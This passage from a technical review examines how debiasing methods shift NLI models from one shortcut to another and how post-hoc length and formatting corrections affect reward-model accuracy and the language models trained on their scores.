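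Debiasing largely worked on the targeted bias. Ordinary training gave reliance scores between 0.85 and 0.99, while reweighting (RW) and product of experts (PoE) brought them all to between 0.47 and 0.50. Confidence regularization (CR) was less precise, with scores from 0.42 to 0.68. The table gives reliance on the hidden bias, then accuracy in per cent on examples without either shortcut. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

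| Task | Hidden, ordinary | Hidden, RW | Hidden, PoE | Hidden, CR | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RW | Accuracy, PoE | Accuracy, CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
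| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

Commonsense inference is the clearest case of bias substitution. Reliance on the targeted bias fell from 0.924 to 0.474 with reweighting and 0.477 with product of experts, while reliance on the hidden bias rose from 0.727 to 1.000 with both. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance level, so the debiased models had not learned to resolve pronouns.

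A challenge set built around the targeted bias would still show a large gain. If the model's predictions don't depend on the right answer, as 50% accuracy suggests, a model that follows the shortcut 92.4% of the time gets only about 8% of bias-conflicting examples right, while one that ignores it gets about half right by chance.

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden bias. Reweighting and product of experts increased it on all six tasks, but confidence regularization increased it on three and reduced it on the other three. Confidence regularization caused a smaller shift, but it left reliance on the targeted bias at 0.683 on commonsense inference and lowered accuracy by nine points on the greater number task.

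The shift was usually larger on harder tasks, but it also occurred on tasks the model could do. Ordinary BERT solved logical inference perfectly when neither shortcut was present, yet reweighting still raised its reliance on the hidden bias from 0.637 to 0.904. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) suggests a reason. It found that deep networks trained on synthetic data sometimes relied more on a feature that was easier to extract than on one that predicted the label better. Checking whether two phrases match is much easier than evaluating a chain of "and" and "or".

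Part of the increase also comes from how reliance is measured. When the two shortcuts suggest different labels, the model's prediction can match only one of them. Once the model stops following the targeted bias, a weak preference for the hidden one can decide the prediction, so measured reliance can rise even if training has not strengthened that preference. The model's behaviour is equally biased either way, but a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned more about the hidden shortcut from debiasing.

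### Debiasing against the only shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues also trained models on data that contained only the targeted bias, to test whether a model learns the task when it has no other planted shortcut. The table gives percentage accuracy on examples without the shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
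| Sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorization | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Debiasing clearly succeeded only on the greater-number task, where reweighting and product of experts each removed reliance on the shortcut and raised accuracy by almost nine points. On factorization and commonsense inference, debiasing removed most or all of the reliance on the shortcut, but accuracy stayed close to 50%. On the remaining tasks, debiasing lowered accuracy, by as much as 15 points when product of experts was used on the sums task.

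They conclude that debiasing can help when the model can learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, and that it can't make a task learnable. The training sets were small, with 2,080 examples for commonsense inference and 5,000 for each number task, so BERT might learn a task it failed here if it had more data.

### How the training data changes the result

Further experiments on lexical inference varied the training data, with both shortcuts agreeing with the label 90% of the time. They included a fourth method, filtering, which deletes every example containing the targeted bias.

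- Frequency of the biases: filtering lost the most accuracy as the biases became more common, because it left fewer examples to learn from.
- Dataset size: reweighting and product of experts became better at ignoring the targeted bias as the dataset grew. Filtering removed that bias at any size.
- Label noise: as the share of wrong labels grew, ordinary training and confidence regularization relied more on the targeted bias, while the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Filtering relied on the hidden bias most of all.

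Label noise is a concern because real datasets always contain some wrong or disputed labels. Noise makes the true feature less reliable, so shortcuts become relatively more useful, and when a method blocks one shortcut, the other becomes the easiest option. Confidence regularization did worse than the other methods in several of these settings, and sometimes did little better than no debiasing.

Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model than BERT, and report that it behaved much the same. The supporting chart is ambiguous because its caption refers to the hidden bias and its axis to the targeted one, so it is weak evidence that substitution also occurs in stronger models.

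### From planted to natural shortcuts

When researchers plant both shortcuts, they can attribute a model's shift from one to the other to the debiasing method, because nothing else differs between the models. These experiments show that bias substitution can happen and can be complete, but not how often it happens with natural data.

In these six tasks the two shortcuts are independent, so reducing the weight of examples with one doesn't weaken the other. Natural shortcuts often occur together, so debiasing against one can also weaken another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, debiasing strengthened some untargeted biases and weakened others, but these effects were mostly small, much weaker than the near-total shift on the planted tasks.

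Evidence from other fields suggests that substitution also occurs outside artificial data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing one shortcut increased reliance on others, both in UrbanCars, an image dataset with controlled cues, and in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods of reducing social bias on ten language models and warn that correcting one bias can worsen others. A later section covers substitution in reward models.

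Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, moved from planted to natural shortcuts in steps. They tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which needs training data divided into groups, called environments, in which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees. IRM looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment. It minimises

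Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose a model uses only a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The best log-odds for its prediction are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the first and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the second. No single output is best in both, so the penalty cannot fall to zero. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments can avoid the penalty.

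The simplest experiment was a toy task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. Dranker and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels and added to each hypothesis a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Next, they added similar marker tokens to SNLI hypotheses and trained BERT. Finally, they studied natural shortcuts, using a bias-only model to sort real examples into bias-aligned, bias-conflicting and neutral ones.

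The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the MNLI row, which gives F1 scores. In the last two columns, the toy-task results are on training data, the marker-token results are on test data with a correlation similar to that in training, and the natural-shortcut results are on bias-aligned examples.

| Setting | Bias-conflicting, ordinary | Bias-conflicting, IRM | Other data, ordinary | Other data, IRM |
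|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task | 0.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 75.4 |
| SNLI with planted tokens | 79.2 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| SNLI, hypothesis-only cues | 62.6 | 65.1 | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 95.4 |

The gain from debiasing on bias-conflicting examples shrank from 100 points in the toy task to 4.3 with planted tokens and 1.5 to 2.5 with natural shortcuts. In the toy task, the added letter predicted the noisy training labels better than the true rule did, so ordinary training relied on it completely. In SNLI, the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the tokens did, so ordinary BERT relied on the tokens less and debiasing had less to correct. IRM also did not fully remove the reliance on the tokens, since a model trained on SNLI without them scored 88.9% on the bias-conflicting test, more than five points above IRM.

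For hypothesis-only cues, IRM lost 6.0 points on bias-aligned examples and gained 2.5 on bias-conflicting ones. On a mix of the two, it would therefore raise accuracy only if fewer than about 30% of the examples were bias-aligned. It also lost 1.8 points on neutral examples. The gain on word overlap was smaller than the standard deviation between IRM runs (3.9 points), so it could be due to chance.

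IRM did worse than ordinary training on HANS, and the scores for each label suggest why. IRM improved on entailments with low overlap but became slightly worse on non-entailments with high overlap, the kind of example that ordinary models get wrong in HANS. Its small average gain on bias-conflicting examples hid this difference.

Dranker and colleagues then varied the amount of data, the share of examples with the shortcut, and how reliably the shortcut predicted the label. IRM's advantage was greatest when all three were high. With too little data, ordinary training did better on natural shortcuts, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A method that works on a strong planted shortcut may therefore do little for a weaker natural one.

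Natural bias-conflicting examples are also harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. In SNLI, annotators agreed much less often on these examples than on others. Some of the remaining gap between aligned and conflicting examples therefore reflects disputed labels, a problem that planting shortcuts avoids.

### Probing for the targeted bias

Experiments with planted shortcuts measure a model's predictions, while a probe tests whether its internal representations contain information about a shortcut. Researchers freeze the trained model, record its representations of the examples, and train a small classifier on them to detect the shortcut.

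Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained linear probes on BERT's summary representation of each sentence pair. One probe classified pairs by whether all the hypothesis words occurred in the premise, another by whether the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise, and a third by the presence of negation words. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced each probing dataset so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

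A probe's accuracy doesn't show how easily it found the information, so they also measured compression. The probe trains on the first 2% of the examples and predicts the labels of the next batch, then trains on a larger share and predicts again, until it has covered the whole set. Each correct label costs −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gave it. Compression is the number of bits that guessing would need, divided by the number the probe needs:

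C = L_uniform / L_online.

The overlap dataset for MNLI has 18,542 examples, and guessing would take one bit per example. A compression of 3.2 reduces the total to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 reduces it to about 3,800. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract.

The table gives some of their MNLI results. The HANS columns show percentage accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. Debiased focal loss reweights examples with an adjustable strength. The versions of debiased focal loss and product of experts shown here use bias-only predictions from TinyBERT.

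| Model | Overlap, compression | HANS, lexical overlap | Subsequence, compression | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

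Ordinary training on MNLI made both shortcuts easier to extract, and debiasing made them easier still. Across methods, the targeted bias was generally easier to extract from models that improved more on challenge sets. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations between extractability and improvement, for different shortcuts and datasets. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation words on MNLI was −0.26.

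Each correlation covers only six to eight models, too few for any of them to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There were also exceptions on SNLI, where confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss improved results on HANS while making the overlap shortcuts harder to extract.

An experiment that varied the strength of a single debiasing method gives better evidence. Debiased focal loss multiplies an example's loss by (1 − β)^γ, where β is the bias weight. An example with β = 0.5 gets half its normal weight when γ is 1, and a sixteenth when γ is 4. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, the overlap shortcuts became steadily easier to extract.

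### Encoded and used information

A model can encode a shortcut without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with NLI models older than BERT. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help predict the label. A probe could still detect the tense of new sentences about as well as in models trained on mixed tenses. For one model design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with mixed tenses.

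Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialised vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 64%, but stayed above chance and was much the same whether or not the training data varied in tense. In an artificial task where the label depended only on the first letter of each string, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter carried no information about the label.

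High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a debiased model still relies on word overlap, and better accuracy on HANS suggests that it relies on overlap less. Debiasing makes the shortcut easier to extract than ordinary training does, possibly because a model has to recognise the shortcut to treat it differently. Confidence regularization, for instance, trains the model to be less confident on examples that the shortcut can solve, which is easier if the model can detect them. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that more extractable bias isn't necessarily harmful.

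Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes, removes a property from the representations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As a control, researchers remove the same number of random directions. If removing overlap changed a debiased model's predictions far more than the control did, that would be evidence that the model still used overlap. Some of that use could be legitimate, because overlap is partly relevant to inference.

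A model can become more robust without its shortcuts becoming easier to extract. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) confirmed on MNLI that reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization all made shortcuts easier to extract. They then designed a method that acts directly on the representations, pulling each example towards others with the same label that a bias-only model confidently gets wrong, and pushing it away from examples with a different label that the bias-only model treats as similar.

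| Method | Overlap probe accuracy | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.8 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | 92.4 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 93.3 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 85.4 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

Their method had the highest HANS score of the four and kept matched accuracy at BERT's level. A version that ignored the shortcut when choosing which examples to pull together and push apart scored 63.2% on HANS, so most of the gain came from how the method selects examples. Overlap became slightly harder to detect, but the probe still detected it with 85.4% accuracy, so the method removed only a small part of the information about the shortcut.

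## Reward models corrected after training

A post-hoc correction changes the scores or activations of an existing reward model, so any change in accuracy on the same response pairs must come from the correction. In most NLI studies, by contrast, the debiased model and its baseline come from separate training runs, so part of the difference between them may be chance. In tests of length corrections, accuracy falls where the longer response is better and rises where the shorter one is, the same kind of trade-off found in NLI. Whether overall accuracy falls depends on the benchmark.

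### Two ways to correct a score for length

The simplest correction is a length penalty,

r′(x) = r(x) − α|x|,

where r(x) is the reward for response x and |x| is its number of characters. The usual value of α is 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters cost one point. A response that much longer than its rival wins only if its uncorrected lead exceeds one point, which is a 73% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

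A fixed α suits some reward models better than others because their scores have different scales. *One Bias After Another* reports that the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 is 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A one-point penalty is therefore more than a third of the average gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B but less than a tenth for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

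Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the model's own scores instead. They assume that each reward is the sum of a quality term and a bonus that depends only on length. Their method, locally weighted regression, has five steps:

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths. This needs no preference labels.
2. For a given response, take a fixed share of the set that is closest to it in length. Give each neighbour the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length from the response and D is the largest such difference among the neighbours.
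3. Fit a straight line of reward on length through the weighted neighbours. The height of the line at the response's own length is its expected reward, r̂(|x|).
4. Repeat the fit with less weight on responses whose rewards lie far from the line.
5. Subtract the expected reward, which gives r′(x) = r(x) − r̂(|x|).

Suppose the expected reward is 1.0 for responses of about 500 characters and 2.2 for those of about 1,500. After correction, a longer response ranks above a shorter one only if its original reward is more than 1.2 points higher.

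The method treats every average difference in reward between long and short responses as bias. This assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the true difference in quality averages zero whatever the two lengths are. If the longer responses in the set are better on average, the regression also subtracts some of the reward that reflects their quality.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the regression reduced the average size of the overall rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the length penalty reduced it to 0.21.

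### A large shift on RM-Bench that the average hides

Shinoda and colleagues tested both corrections and their own neuron-editing method, CIRM, on two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct response is the more elaborate one in Easy pairs and the plainer one in Hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
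|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

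The regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 28.8 points on Easy pairs and raised it by 30.3 on Hard pairs, but the average stayed at 71.3%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the average held because exactly half of the benchmark's pairs of unequal style are bias-aligned. The correction would break even on these pairs if 51% of them were bias-aligned (30.3 / (30.3 + 28.8)). At 50%, the gain slightly exceeds the loss, and a small loss on Normal pairs offsets the difference.

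The regression also overcorrected. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on Easy and Hard. FsfairX scored 39 points higher on Easy than on Hard before the regression and 20 points lower afterwards, so it ended up biased towards the plainer response.

The length penalty was milder than the regression. It gained 1.6 points on Hard for each point lost on Easy, while the regression gained about one.

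### The same regression on RewardBench

On RewardBench, the regression raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. The percentages that Shinoda and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so one can calculate how many pairs FsfairX ranked correctly. The last group presumably consists of pairs of equal length, since neither length correction changed its results.

| Pairs | Number | No correction | Length penalty | Regression | CIRM |
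|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 885 | 842 | 827 | 827 | 843 |
| Better response is shorter | 1,210 | 943 | 1,030 | 1,040 | 944 |
| Remaining pairs | 315 | 304 | 304 | 304 | 305 |
| All | 2,410 | 2,089 | 2,161 | 2,171 | 2,092 |

After the regression correction, the reward model ranked 15 fewer bias-aligned pairs correctly and 97 more bias-conflicting ones. Of the pairs with unequal lengths, 42% are bias-aligned, so the benchmark gives more weight to the gain than to the loss.

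The share of aligned pairs is only part of the explanation, however. On RewardBench, the regression lost 1.7 percentage points on aligned pairs and gained 8.0 on conflicting ones, so it would have raised accuracy on any test set with fewer than about 83% aligned pairs. The main difference from RM-Bench is the much smaller loss on aligned pairs. RM-Bench's wrong answers often differ from the right ones by a single error, so the gap in reward is tiny and a length correction can reverse it. The gap is probably larger on RewardBench.

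RewardBench also favours corrections that go too far. Huang and colleagues note that always picking the shorter response scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its Chat Hard section. Regression raised the average score of their 33 reward models by 2.9 points, and regression combined with the length penalty raised it by 3.1. Five models lost accuracy with regression alone, by at most about one point.

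The average gain was largest when the subtracted term was multiplied by 1.4, although a multiplier of 1 already brings the correlation with length to about zero. The best score on RewardBench therefore came from models that the correction had pushed towards short answers.

Neither benchmark measures how a correction would affect accuracy on a reward model's own preference distribution. In the training sets that Singhal and colleagues studied, choosing the longer response was slightly better than chance, which suggests an aligned share a little above half. At 55%, gains and losses as large as those on RM-Bench would lower accuracy on pairs that differ in style by about 2.2 points, while changes as large as those on RewardBench would raise it by 2.7. The closest thing to a test on matched data is a safeguard in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which limits each edit by how far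 it lowers accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues cite the NLI trade-off that Utama and colleagues described and present CIRM as a way to avoid it. CIRM targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap between prompt and response.

CIRM first runs the reward model on 500 RewardBench pairs and records every neuron's activation after the last token. For each feature, it selects the k neurons whose activations have the highest correlations with that feature and the k with the lowest. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 pairs. Those neurons then contribute the same amount to both responses in a pair, so they can no longer raise one score above the other.

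For FsfairX, CIRM avoided the trade-off mainly because it changed very little. Easy accuracy rose by half a point and Hard accuracy fell by almost a point, the reverse of what debiasing should do. On RewardBench, the model ranked three more of the 2,410 pairs correctly. The length bias remained when the model labelled new preference data, where it preferred the longer response in about 63% of pairs both with and without CIRM.

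The choice of k may explain this. Shinoda and colleagues tuned the values of k for all five features together on the same 500 pairs, which resulted in 1,900 neurons for FsfairX, or 0.085% of the total. If the search favoured overall accuracy, removing more bias would not in itself have made a setting more likely to be chosen.

For GRM, the search selected 21,500 neurons (1.7%), and the effects went in the intended direction. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points and Easy accuracy fell by 0.5. The share of pairs in which GRM scored the longer response higher fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it scored the one with more exclamation marks higher fell from 67.6% to 61.9%.

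GRM gained almost four points on Hard for each point lost on Easy, compared with about two under the length penalty. But a weak correction may lose less on Easy for each point gained on Hard, whatever the method, as the comparison between penalty and regression suggests. A fairer test would reduce α until the penalty also gained 1.9 points on Hard, then compare the losses on Easy, but Shinoda and colleagues used only one value of α.

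CIRM also lowered both models' accuracy by about one point on pairs where the better response has fewer paragraph breaks, even though paragraph breaks are one of the features it targets. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edits for different features may interfere with each other. The length penalty, which doesn't target paragraphs, raised FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs from 75.6% to 86.6%, presumably because responses with more paragraphs tend to be longer.

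### Switching off formatting features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so altering it to reduce a bias can also remove useful information. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

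SteerRM used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then strip the formatting without changing the words. For each feature, it measured how much the activation differed between the two versions, then ranked the features by the average difference divided by the variability of that difference. This favours features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently. It kept the top ten, most of them in the model's early layers, where Shinoda and colleagues also found most of their neurons. During scoring, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero, reconstructs the activations from the remaining features, and passes the result to the next layer.

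The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in per cent before and after the correction for six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
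| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by an average of 5.1, and the trade-off appears in all six models. With these averages, overall accuracy improves only if Easy pairs make up less than about 59% of the data. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss on Easy pairs to the removal of a shortcut, which is reasonable, since a model that relied on formatting would have got some of those pairs right for the wrong reason.

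That explanation doesn't cover Normal pairs, in which both responses have the same style. Accuracy on them fell in every model, by one point on average, so the edit probably also removed a little useful information. Much of the style bias remained. Easy accuracy still exceeds Hard accuracy by 17 to 42 points, partly because RM-Bench varies length as well as Markdown.

A cruder edit did far more damage. Sun and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for Markdown and plain versions and subtracted it from every response's activations at each layer. Skywork's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal but rose to 81.5% on Hard, so the model now strongly preferred plain responses.

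Reusing features across models was also risky. When Sun and colleagues applied the ten features found in Skywork to Tulu, Hard accuracy rose by 28 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 38 and Normal accuracy by 10. Tulu may use the same features to judge whether an answer is clear and well organised.

### Training language models on corrected scores

Developers mostly use reward models to train language models, so benchmark accuracy matters less than the language models that result. Shinoda and colleagues took five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and used each reward model, with and without correction, to pick the best and the worst. They then trained two language models on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely.

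They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one of its own. The raw win rate is how often the trained model wins, and the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would win if the two responses were equally long. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o rates responses from 1 to 10. The table shows the results when FsfairX labelled the data, with AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

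| Language model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No DPO | 26.1 | 32.1 | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 | 7.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | Regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 | 7.62 |
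| Gemma-2-9B | No DPO | 48.4 | 40.2 | 1,507 | 7.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 55.3 | 58.6 | 1,931 | 8.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Length penalty | 61.0 | 54.6 | 1,611 | 8.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Regression | 60.6 | 51.3 | 1,522 | 7.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CIRM | 57.8 | 60.5 | 1,923 | 8.15 |

Both length corrections raised the length-controlled win rate by five to six points and lowered the raw win rate by three to seven. Huang and colleagues found larger length-controlled gains using regression with FsfairX, from 41.8% to 51.4% for Llama and from 62.8% to 69.5% for Gemma.

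The raw win rate could have fallen because the responses got shorter, even if their quality stayed the same, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when it acts as a judge. The MT-Bench scores are weak evidence that quality did fall. The regression lowered the score for both language models, while the length penalty lowered one model's score slightly and raised the other's.

The penalty clearly overcorrected when GRM was the labeller. GRM preferred the longer response in 54.9% of pairs without a correction and in only 25.7% with the penalty. Gemma trained on the penalised labels gave shorter AlpacaEval answers than Gemma without DPO (1,400 characters against 1,507), and its raw win rate fell from 57.2% to 50.0%.

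CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and the raw win rate in three. MT-Bench scores rose in two combinations and fell in two. But CIRM hardly changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer response, so reduced length bias can't explain the gains with FsfairX as the labeller.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, since Shinoda and colleagues report only one score per setting, with no spread across training runs. When they left the neurons for exclamation marks out of the correction, only 100 of the 1,900 in FsfairX, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the result with no correction. CIRM also improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in three of the four combinations, but by at most one point.

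Oddly, Gemma used more exclamation marks after training on GRM's length-corrected labels. Its MT-Bench responses contained 0.50 on average with uncorrected labels, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with regression. Both corrections weakened GRM's preference for responses with more exclamation marks, so the labels don't provide evidence of a shift from one bias to another. With FsfairX as the labeller, the number of exclamation marks didn't rise.

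### Projecting out a probe direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues remove a bias from the reward model's final representation, just before the layer that turns it into a score. To find the direction that encodes length, they took correct answers to grade-school maths problems and had a language model rewrite them at greater length, from 171 words to 477 on average. The average representation of the long versions minus that of the short ones, scaled to length one, gives the probe direction p. The corrected representation is

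h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how verbose the response appears to the model, and α = 1 removes that component completely.

If the final layer is linear, so that r = w·h + b, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h).

The projection works like a length penalty whose size comes from the model. It lowers the scores of verbose responses if the model rewards verbosity (w·p is positive) and raises them if the model penalises verbosity (w·p is negative), whereas a hand-set penalty can only push scores in one direction.

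The correction needs to address bias against long answers as well as bias towards them, because newer reward models tend to penalise verbosity on these problems. The table shows the percentage of times each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words, before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
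| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. On bias-aligned pairs, where the correct answer was long, it scored 83.7% only because it favored long answers. The projection removed that bias, so the model's score on these pairs fell to near chance with almost no loss of real ability.

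The other four models had the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and the models ended up ranking some concise wrong answers above longer correct ones. The projection raised accuracy on the long answers by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on the short ones by at most a point.

### How large a loss counts as none

Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 to check for side effects. The length projection lowered the average over the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B lost 0.8 points, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9, and DeBERTa lost 2.2. DeBERTa's loss means little, because it started at 26.4% and random guessing scores 25% on most of the benchmark.

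The conclusion that the correction doesn't significantly degrade accuracy is based on a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was five points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

A five-point margin is wide by the standards of the NLI research. Product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, and Utama and colleagues considered that loss large enough to design a new method to avoid it. A loss of that size could still pass the five-point test. AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss is larger than 1.6 points. The test rules out serious damage, but it can't show that the correction causes no loss.

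The projection may have caused AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss by tying its rewards more closely to response length. The correlation between the two on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that long responses are more often wrong in two of that benchmark's domains. The same model can therefore undervalue length on maths problems and still score longer responses higher elsewhere.

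### Length across prompts and within a prompt

A reward model that picks the best of several candidates compares only responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues fit their regression to responses from all prompts together, which can distort the estimated effect of length. Suppose requests for essays produce long answers with high rewards, and factual questions produce short answers with lower rewards. The fitted curve then rises with length even if length has no effect on reward among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting that curve penalises the longer candidates for every prompt.

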